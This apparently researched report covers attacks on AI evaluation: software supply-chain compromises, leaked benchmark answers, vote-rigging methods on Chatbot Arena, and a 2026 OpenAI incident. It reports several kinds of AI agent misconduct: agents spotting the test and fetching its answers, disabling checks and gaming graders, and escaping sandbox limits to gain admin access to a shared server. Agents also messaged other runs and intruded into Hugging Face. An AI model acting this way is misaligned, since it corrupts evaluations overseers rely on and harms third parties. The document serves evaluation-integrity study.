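Attackers had already used PyPI to reach machine-learning developers. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a major library for building neural networks. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test builds could get this package instead of the real component, and it copied files and login keys from their machines. In December 2024, attackers broke into the automated release process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

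Most malware on PyPI, like the PyTorch impostor, comes in a new package with a misleading name. Malware inside an established package is rarer, but checking the name doesn't protect against it.

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a file that LiteLLM's staff published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which they then used to steal credentials from two engineers.

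LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker, who could now act as two engineers, started and approved one. The October attacker thus took control of LiteLLM's release process, which the March attackers had bypassed, so proof that a package came through the official process would not have shown that it was safe.

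The malicious version was on PyPI for a little under two hours. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used through stolen Amazon cloud accounts. Criminals do this to run AI services at a victim's expense. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and no organisation had confirmed a resulting breach by late October.

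### Stolen data and altered data

The public evidence on the Mercor breach concerns copying, although the case is often described as an attack on AI training. Statements from Mercor and the police describe theft, as do the press and technical accounts cited here, and none of them reports that anyone altered tasks, graders or expert labels. Copying a training task does not affect what a model learns from the original, but editing the task, its grader or its labels may.

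LiteLLM carries requests to AI models and brings back their answers, so malicious code inside it could in principle have changed either. Datadog's step-by-step analysis of the malware describes how it stole secrets, kept itself installed and spread to other machines, but does not mention any changes to this traffic.

The attackers' apparent motives also make alteration less likely. TeamPCP said publicly that it wanted to work with extortion groups, and Lapsus$ put Mercor's data up for auction. Neither group would make money by secretly changing a grader. But on March 22 the campaign's operators also used a script that wiped computers it identified as Iranian, so money was not their only motive, and they might also be willing to corrupt data without profiting from it.

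The intruder may also have had the opportunity to tamper with Mercor's files. A credential that lets someone read a file often lets them change it, and the malware's hidden program could run whatever the attackers sent it. Mercor hasn't said which of its systems the intruder could write to. A few changes could have been enough, since Guo and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned tasks to plant a backdoor. Customers who kept the work on their own platforms were better protected, unless the intruder also obtained an expert's login for those platforms.

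Mercor has not said publicly whether its investigators looked for altered files. Its notice describes working out what an intruder downloaded, which is a different task from checking whether every remaining file is correct. That check would require comparing the files with copies made before March 24, and files created during the six days of access may have no earlier copy. Mercor gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so some may know whether their files were altered. Alteration seems unlikely on the public evidence, but nobody outside Mercor and its customers can rule it out.

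Theft can still damage training and testing later. If the stolen material includes test answers, posting them online could contaminate later tests. Anyone who obtained a grader's source code could study it for mistakes and design tasks or answers to exploit them. Whether Lapsus$ has such material is unconfirmed. A developer who used Mercor's tasks for testing would be wise to treat them as possibly public after the breach, even if no files were altered.

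## BrowseComp and the problem of testing agents on the live web

Test answers can reach the public web without being stolen. Researchers quote test questions in their papers, other people upload copies of whole tests, and an agent that searches the web during a test may find either. This happened with BrowseComp, a test of web research that OpenAI released in 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its published score for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had drawn eleven of its answers from material about the test. The score fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a similar leak can matter much more in a test with fewer tasks.

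### Fixed answers on a changing web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online but easy to check. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), writers started with a fact and worked backwards to a question that combined several clues, each of which fit many things. They then confirmed that the answer was not on the first page of results for five different Google searches, and that several OpenAI models could not find it. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. At launch, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved about half of the questions.

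BrowseComp's question writers chose answers that would not change over time, but the pages supporting those answers do change. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, points out that pages move or disappear, which makes it unfair to compare results from different dates. Some BrowseComp questions had already lost their supporting pages, and the *UniACE* team had to send agents back to the web to look for replacements.

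The search engine changes too, usually without outsiders knowing how. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on the same questions and documents with two search tools. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches text by meaning. If a search company made a similar improvement between two live tests, the model tested second could score much higher without being any better.

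When papers about a popular test print a few example questions with their answers, those answers end up on the web, which makes the questions easier for later agents.

### The eleven answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports single-agent runs of BrowseComp and a multi-agent run, in which a coordinating agent divides the searching among other agents that report back to it. After the model's release, Anthropic improved its automated check for unintended solutions and applied it to the multi-agent run and the best single-agent run.

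The check flagged eleven answers in the multi-agent run. Nine came from ordinary public leaks, which Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* traces to research papers, conference submissions and GitHub issues. In the other two, the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

Anthropic corrected the two scores in different ways. The numbers of correct answers in this table follow from the published percentages.

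| | Multi-agent run | Best single-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged answers | 11 | 3 |
| Share of 1,266 questions | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Correction | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions | Marked the answers wrong |
| Correct answers, before and after | 1,099 → 1,096 | 1,063 → 1,060 |
| Score, before and after | 86.81% → 86.57% | 83.97% → 83.73% |

Eight of the eleven answers were still correct on the rerun, so the multi-agent score fell by three questions. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the score would have been 1,088 / 1,266, or 85.94%.

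Neither method is quite fair. Marking an answer wrong penalises the model for questions it could have solved without the leak, which on this evidence is most of them. Rerunning the questions counts every new failure as an effect of removing the leak. The model had answered all eleven correctly the first time, so the rerun could only lower its score, and some of the three failures may have been bad luck.

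Both corrections are small compared with the score's standard error, which for a score near 87% on 1,266 questions is √(0.866 × 0.134 / 1,266), or about one percentage point. The leaks that Anthropic found therefore don't meaningfully change the estimate of what Opus 4.6 could do. But the count includes only the leaks that the check detected, and an earlier version of the check had missed some. In February, Anthropic had also found three more contaminated answers on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, after improving its check there.

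### Search queries that turn into pages

Anthropic also found that one test run can unintentionally leave material on the web for the next. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each visitor's search. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a test-taking agent's query may contain part of the question or a guess at the answer, which the site then puts into the new page's address. Search engines can list that page, and a later agent with the same question may find it because it will probably search for similar words. One of Anthropic's agents correctly concluded that the odd pages in its results came from earlier agents working on the same puzzle.

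The post compares these pages to the scent trails that ants leave for each other. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, coordination through marks left in a shared environment. The mechanism is similar, but the result is less so, because an ant trail leads to food, whereas a shop page with someone's guess in its address is no evidence that the guess is right. These agents were also not trying to communicate, unlike the agents that left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server in 2026.

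No one knows whether the pages affect scores. They could save a later agent some work or lead it to pursue the same wrong guess. The post suggests that they also make an agent more confident that it is taking a test, but says Anthropic published too little detail to show whether agents that saw the pages settled on the same searches sooner. For now, the pages are better evidence that tests on the live web interfere with each other than that any score is wrong.

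The problem may grow as a test is reused. Each run can add pages, and they are likely to cluster around the phrases the next agent will try, since different agents tend to break up a question in similar ways. The post suggests searching the main shopping sites for a test's questions before its release and after each round of testing, to see what pages have built up.

### How often agents find the answers

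*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, had described the more ordinary kind of leak. The researchers tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, and on two other question sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. They recorded every source each agent retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those sources was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

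About 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam met that definition, compared with about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In some traces, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copied dataset and submitted that instead.

Contaminated questions might simply have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam was about half a point (0.034 × 15). This test measures the effect of leaks more convincingly than Anthropic's rerun, because the researchers selected questions by what the agent had retrieved, not by whether it had answered correctly.

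Hugging Face was probably not the only source. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that some later pages had helped. The date filter relied on incomplete information about when pages appeared, so the comparison is only a rough check. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read its dataset previews.

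A follow-up study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much more leakage on older tests. It examined six sets of medical questions, mainly using the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its tentative answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% one step later.

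The headline figure, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, seems to overstate the effect of copying. It appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them but 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no sign of a test dataset. Those 77 may have been harder. The detector found an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, so the copying it detected can have raised the overall score by at most two percentage points.

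A high leakage rate also doesn't necessarily inflate a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without the leaked pages. The same leakage would have been much more misleading on a test where the model scored poorly without search.

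### Tests that turn on a few tasks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its own past test records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the test works in practice. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the agent obtains information that reveals the solution, from *grader gaming*, which is reward hacking aimed at the scoring program.

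| Test | What the agents did | Share of records (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The first two rows show contamination, and the others show grader gaming. The percentages count only successful cheating, and CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* similarly reports that all five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity tasks.

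These low averages can hide a serious effect on a small test. CAISI used 40 Cybench tasks and 15 CVE-Bench tasks, so one false success adds 2.5 percentage points to a model's Cybench score and 6.7 to its CVE-Bench score. The false successes on CVE-Bench were also concentrated in a few tasks, where several models had found the same loophole.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least three of 15 dangerous tasks. A model that can solve only two on its own will reach that threshold if it finds the solution to one more. If each task independently has a 0.87% chance of contamination, as in Anthropic's multi-agent run, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.9913¹⁵, or about 12%. At the 3.4% rate that the Scale AI team found on Humanity's Last Exam, it is about 40%. Not every leak would change a result, since the model might have solved the task anyway, but the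 risk is far larger than a quarter-point correction to BrowseComp suggests.

Real results sometimes fall close to the thresholds used to assess a model's risk. Opus 4.6, for example, roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. The company still ruled it out, relying mainly on a staff survey and impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. The thresholds did not depend on BrowseComp, but a few false successes could affect any decision that close.

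A leaked answer normally makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, this will probably lead the developer to add an unnecessary safeguard, which is better than leaving out a necessary one. The greater danger may come later, if the developer has had several false alarms and dismisses a real success as another leak.

### Remedies and what they cost

A *blocklist* stops an agent from opening sites known to carry test material. A short list makes the test only slightly less realistic, although sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face are also useful for legitimate research. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied a blocklist to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. But someone has to know about a leak before they can block it. A shopping site can create a new page for every query, and Anthropic found that blocking individual addresses was not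 enough.

Test designers can mark their files with a *canary string*, an unusual piece of text that helps AI companies find the test in their data and remove it. This is meant to protect training data, but even there it works only if everyone who copies the test keeps the string. Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face with the string removed.

Evaluators can instead allow only approved sites. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests will still permit package installation and some approved sites. Agents had mostly used the internet to install packages, but one model used a package installer to get a later version of the code it was supposed to fix. The drawback of offline testing is that agents can't consult documentation as a working programmer can.

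An approved source can still contain the answers. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to search a restricted set of sources, on 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from articles in the medical database PubMed.

A *frozen copy* gives every agent the same documents and the same search tool. Agents cannot add pages to it, which removes the shopping-site problem. To build one for BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues first used OpenAI's model o3 to find pages supporting each known answer, but it failed for 124 of the 1,266 questions. They dropped another 137 because they could not download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, and 830 questions remained. The collection has 100,195 documents, including many chosen because they look relevant but do not contain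 the answer.

The frozen version is therefore a somewhat different test. It has lost a third of the questions, perhaps including many of the hardest to research, and the agent searches a small library built around the rest. Newer versions have larger libraries. *CORE* (2026) uses one that pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million web documents that others had collected for a different purpose. *CORE* also uses a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, which is too old to contain BrowseComp leaks.

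Frozen copies of the web may sacrifice less realism than one would expect. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on local collections of web pages and then tested them on the live web. These agents did as well as agents trained with live search, and waiting for search results took 0.8 seconds per search-heavy attempt instead of 186. This suggests that searching a good copy takes much the same skill as searching the live web, but the evidence is about training and doesn't prove that a frozen test ranks agents in the same order as a live one.

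A single frozen copy cannot test whether an agent notices that the world has changed. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) asks agents for recommendations where a recent event has ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum that has temporarily closed. Agents did up to 27.5 points worse on these requests than when asked about the event directly, and in more than half of the failures they had not searched directly to check whether the relevant fact had changed. *TimeWarp* offers a partial substitute by rebuilding several versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, so researchers control what changes between them, but it tests how agents cope with a redesigned site rather than whether they notice recent events.

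With *private questions*, agents still search the live web, but no answer key is published. The test loses little realism, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one, the appearance of the questions themselves in training data. A private question written from a public case report may still be easy for a model that trained on the report. If an agent searches for a private question on the live web, its queries may also end up on a shopping site, so the question can become partly public the first time anyone uses it.

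In *trace review*, a person or another model checks the agent's traces for copied answers. This doesn't restrict the agent, so it doesn't make the test less realistic. CAISI's reviewing models worked better when they had the intended solution to compare with, and the centre combines several of them because any one may be wrong. On one set of medical questions, Wang and colleagues' automated detector found 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms. Outsiders can't review the traces of most commercial agents, which show only a summary and a list of links.

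The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A frozen copy is clearly better for comparing two models, since a change in the search engine alone could affect scores more than the difference between the models. A live test is hard to replace for learning what an agent can do for a user today, and a blocklist with careful trace review seems the best protection for it. The resulting score describes one run on one date. Angulo and colleagues recommend that whoever publishes a score report the contamination checks for that run, because the test's designers cannot vouch for it. None of the 41 evaluation documents in their audit addressed all five kinds.

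### Has anyone planted pages on purpose?

The leaks at Anthropic and Scale AI and the answers that CAISI's agents looked up are all cases of contamination. Authors were publishing research, shops were attracting customers, and competitors were explaining how they had solved a puzzle. The unmarked copies on Hugging Face are the least clear case, because whoever removed the canary string may have wanted to hide the copies from filters or may just have been tidying up a file.

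No study or report cited here documents anyone planting pages to change the result of a live-web test. Both the Scale AI team and Wang and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to manipulate tests in this way. A high score helps sell a model, so the motive is plausible, and people already plant pages for training crawlers.

Malicious pages reach agents through search. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports that the security company AIR Security sent 4,719 ordinary programming queries to eight search services. All eight returned content already known to be malicious, in 534 searches altogether. The company has an interest in finding threats. Nothing suggests that these pages targeted a test, but an agent taking a test on the live web with the same search services could encounter them.

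Planting would also be hard to prove. A trace shows which page an agent copied from but not why someone published it, and the operator of a live-web test keeps no record of who changed the pages.

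## Chatbot Arena and rankings decided by anonymous votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors to a public website, so anyone can try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. BrowseComp has a fixed answer key, and an outsider who wants to change its results has to reach the agent through the web. In 2025, two research teams estimated that a few hundred false votes would be enough for some small moves in the Chatbot Arena ranking, while larger moves would take thousands. Both teams ran their tests on records of past votes and cast none on the live site.

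Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

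### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number. The gap between two numbers determines how often one competitor should beat the other. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula on the scale that Arena uses:

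P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the main ranking with 1507 points and the model in twentieth place had 1482, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). For this 25-point gap, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)), or 53.6%, that a voter would prefer the leader to the twentieth model.

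This crowding makes rankings easy to change. Suppose two models have met 1,000 times and won 500 each, so their ratings are equal. If someone adds 50 false votes for model A, its 550 wins to 500 give it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(550/500), or about 17 points. In September, the whole top ten fitted within 15 points. If the models had met 50,000 times, the same 50 votes would have produced a lead of only a third of a point. Real ratings depend on many opponents, but a model's rating is still harder to change when it has a long voting record.

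### How many votes changed the ranking

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) added simulated false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. They assumed that the attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether the target model had written an anonymous answer. The attacker faced no defences and voted only when the target seemed to be present.

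| Change in the target's place | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker can't choose which models appear, so each useful vote takes more than 60 prompts. The third-ranked model was hard to push down because it already had 77,509 votes, about five times as many as the leader. According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes under 1,000 votes, but two of the eight such moves among the top five took more.

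Min and colleagues looked for a more efficient attack. The software fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the target's rating. Their attacker therefore voted in every comparison, including those without the target. They used about 1.7 million past votes, and in their main test the attacker knew every model's identity and nobody else was voting. With 20,000 false votes, the target rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it.

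The attack was weaker but still worked under assumptions less favorable to the attacker. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, a target model that started in 92nd place rose by four to six places. Adding 100,000 genuine votes reduced the attacker's gain by at most about one place.

The two papers count votes differently, which makes the second attack seem to need more votes than it does. Min and colleagues count every comparison, even one where the attacker abstains, so their 20,000 votes correspond to the prompts in the table. On that basis the two studies agree fairly well, since about 20,000 comparisons moved a lower-ranked model four places when the attacker voted only on the target model. The abstract by Min and colleagues mentions "hundreds" of votes, but the ten-place rise took 20,000.

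Arena's main text ranking has since grown to more than five million votes on about 300 models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found in offline tests on about 100,000 public votes for 55 models that raising a model two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds, the same rise in the main ranking could take up to 100,000 false votes. Arena's separate rankings for code and search are much closer in size to the dataset tested.

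### What the defences cost honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues warned Arena's operators in August 2024, and Min and colleagues warned them a month later. Both teams published in 2025. Arena's staff supplied the simulation software for the first study and became co-authors. They said in the paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and the operators were adding logins and more tests to tell people from programs.

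None of these measures makes rigging impossible, since a rich attacker could simply pay many real people to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore ask how much each measure adds to the price:

total cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + preparation

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so preparation is almost the only expense, at about $440.

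Requiring logins means each account takes more effort to create. This is little trouble for honest visitors, most of whom already have an email address or phone number. But people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, and the votes would then reflect a different kind of use.

*Rate limits* lower m. If an attack takes 45,000 prompts and each account may submit 100, the attacker needs 450 accounts. The researchers suggest the median number of prompts per user as one possible limit. Because it is the median, half of the honest users would want to submit at least that many prompts, and the limit would block the most prompts from the most active volunteers.

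*Rejecting repeated prompts* raises the cost of an action to about $2.20, because the attacker has to prepare each new prompt separately. Moving from second place to first would then cost about $99,000 instead of $440. This looks like the best value of the measures in the study, although it may not work against a model whose answers are easy to recognise. It would also discard the votes of honest visitors who try the same favourite test question on every new model.

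One way to detect unusual voters is to compare each person's choices with those of typical users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used a test that would wrongly flag about one in a hundred honest voters by chance, and probably more among people with uncommon tastes. It caught careless attackers but mostly missed those who imitated ordinary voters. The team then tried publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that anyone who used them to imitate ordinary voters would stand out. Larger errors improved detection but also made the ranking less accurate for honest visitors.

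Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes that went against a strong favourite. At the strictest setting, their attack still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter also discards honest votes, which seems a serious drawback. If one model would normally beat another 75% of the time, the filter throws away the other 25% of honest votes, and the favourite appears never to lose.

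Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places in the rankings through the choice of prompts alone, for example by asking questions in a language that the favoured model handled well. Every vote in this attack can be honest, so checking voters would not reveal it. Adding copies of unrelated models also moved some target models by up to 15 places. They propose giving groups of similar prompts equal weight and changing the rating formula so that results among weak models count for less. The new formula reduced the largest gain from added models to eight places but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

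### Arena in 2026

Arena has continued to tighten its rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its vote filters more consistently across the site, which changed the rankings very little. The small change is mildly reassuring, but the filters may still miss some false votes. Since March, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Previously, other members of a chat community could vote too.

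In May, Arena started counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons. This adds many votes, so a fixed number of false ones has less effect on the rankings. The change also introduced two biases not caused by tampering. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them.

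AI companies can also distort the ranking without false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. LMArena partly disputes this criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Outsiders also have a financial reason to interfere. Polymarket's betting market *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* had $6 million in trading volume and paid out based on which company had the highest Arena score at noon on December 31. Polymarket's *Next Google Gemini Model* uses Arena's ranking in 2026. In September, first place led second by only two points, less than the margin of error on either score, so a small campaign could in principle decide such a bet.

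### From preferences to safety tests

The main ranking measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe. LMArena describes these preferences as subjective. A visitor who asks for help with something dangerous may well vote for the model that provides it, and a model that correctly refuses would then lose rating points.

In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which comes closer to a safety test. It checks records of agents working for real users for unauthorised actions, statements credited to the wrong source and false claims to have finished a task. People can't rig it with votes in the same way, but they still choose the tasks. If many users gave one model easy tasks, it would have fewer chances to fail. Nobody has published a test of how much this could change the index.

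Organisers of safety tests that pay crowd workers to label answers can check who the workers are, which is an advantage over Arena. But these tests may collect far fewer judgements, so each false label counts for more. Giving every answer to three workers and taking the majority view would stop any one worker from deciding the result. Even a well-controlled panel may not share the judgement of the people a test is meant to represent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite research in which paid online workers rated generated text very differently from schoolteachers.

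*Public submissions* can skew an evaluation even when the grading is honest. For example, a collection of harmful requests from volunteers could fill up with ones that a particular model already refuses, which would raise that model's safety score. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if developers reuse a skewed set of prompts to evaluate later models, the results will favour models similar to the one that benefited first.

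*Model judges* replace the human voters, but logins and rate limits do little to protect a model. Min and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled a judge model into giving good marks. One such weakness can affect every answer the judge reads, whereas a dishonest voter affects one comparison at a time. In October, Arena began using a model to decide whether agents had made command-line mistakes, because its simpler rules had misjudged some cases. This change is reasonable if accidental errors are the main problem, but it gives attackers a new target.

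### The public record on deliberate rigging

No source cited here documents an outsider deliberately rigging a safety evaluation. The vote counts in all three studies come from simulations. The closest thing to a real case is an anonymous forum user's claim to have manipulated the preference ranking to win bets. The operators replied that their protections filter out such votes, and the user's claim remains unconfirmed.

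It is also unclear whether bettors have manipulated other public rankings. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a song that briefly topped a US Spotify chart while people were betting on it. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial, but there is no public proof that anyone with a bet was behind them.

A safety evaluation probably attracts fewer attackers now because there is less money to be made from its result. That could change if customers or regulators start choosing models by a public safety ranking. Rigging would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a false vote looks the same as an honest vote from someone with unusual taste. When Arena announced its filter for unusual voters, it did not say how many votes it had removed. Publishing that number regularly would be an easy way to show whether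 anyone is trying to rig the ranking.

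## OpenAI's shared package server in 2026

Unauthorised changes can also come from inside a system that, unlike Chatbot Arena, is closed to strangers. From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing left messages for one another on an internal server meant for installing software, although most of them were supposed to work alone. During cybersecurity tests in July, about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. Anything one agent wrote on the server could become part of another agent's environment, so the test runs were no longer separate.

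### A server that agents could write to

Many of OpenAI's containers had no internet access, so agents installed software from an internal package mirror, a server running JFrog's Artifactory.

The server was vulnerable because agents could also write to it. According to OpenAI, many runs shared one credential that let them add files without exploiting any flaw. Even if two containers can't contact each other directly, one can still pass files to the other by writing to a server that the other reads.

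The messages began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file on the server by accident. On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents started finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. By May 26, agents had used information from the notes to help them reach the internet.

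On July 4 the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. The staff took the server offline, had a rebuilt one running on July 6, and removed the shared credential from new runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the rebuild cleared the notes only as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

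Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were using the channel again, putting their messages in the names of folders instead of inside files. This required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had closed the old way of writing to the server but had not made the server read-only for agents.

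The new channel's main message board began on the evening of July 8 with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents also reached the public internet from their sandboxes. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

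### The tasks that no model had solved

The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The model proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

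Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can use, because the company wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of time had more opportunity to explore the server and find the messages.

Agents were most likely to have had help on the tasks that every earlier model had failed. These tasks are also the most likely to reveal a new ability, so evaluators will take notice if a model solves one. The average score on the whole benchmark may have been affected less, because the 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the July tests.

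Some of the earlier results may also have been unreliable. METR reports that ExploitGym's designers consider 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible to solve through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the designers' estimate is too high, or models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 of these tasks another way.

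### Scores that no longer reflected separate attempts

According to Redwood Research, agents had developed a way within four hours to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the answer was correct, so an agent could have passed by submitting an answer produced this way.

The agents didn't know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the model used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for ways to get around that check, which OpenAI had not included in its version. OpenAI says none of this work improved their scores.

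In its first public account of the intrusion, on July 21, OpenAI said that the models were looking for secret information they could use to cheat the evaluation. METR concludes instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since they already had the answers. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found this to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The reviewers didn't have time to check these labels in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to distinguish.

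It is unclear how many agents passed by using a shared answer. METR didn't carefully examine the agents' final submissions, and many of the most active runs stopped suddenly on July 12 for unknown reasons. OpenAI's report gives no corrected scores.

Even without copied answers, communication between runs makes a score less precise. Evaluators average many attempts because chance successes and failures tend to cancel out, but this works best when the attempts are independent. If *n* attempts have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

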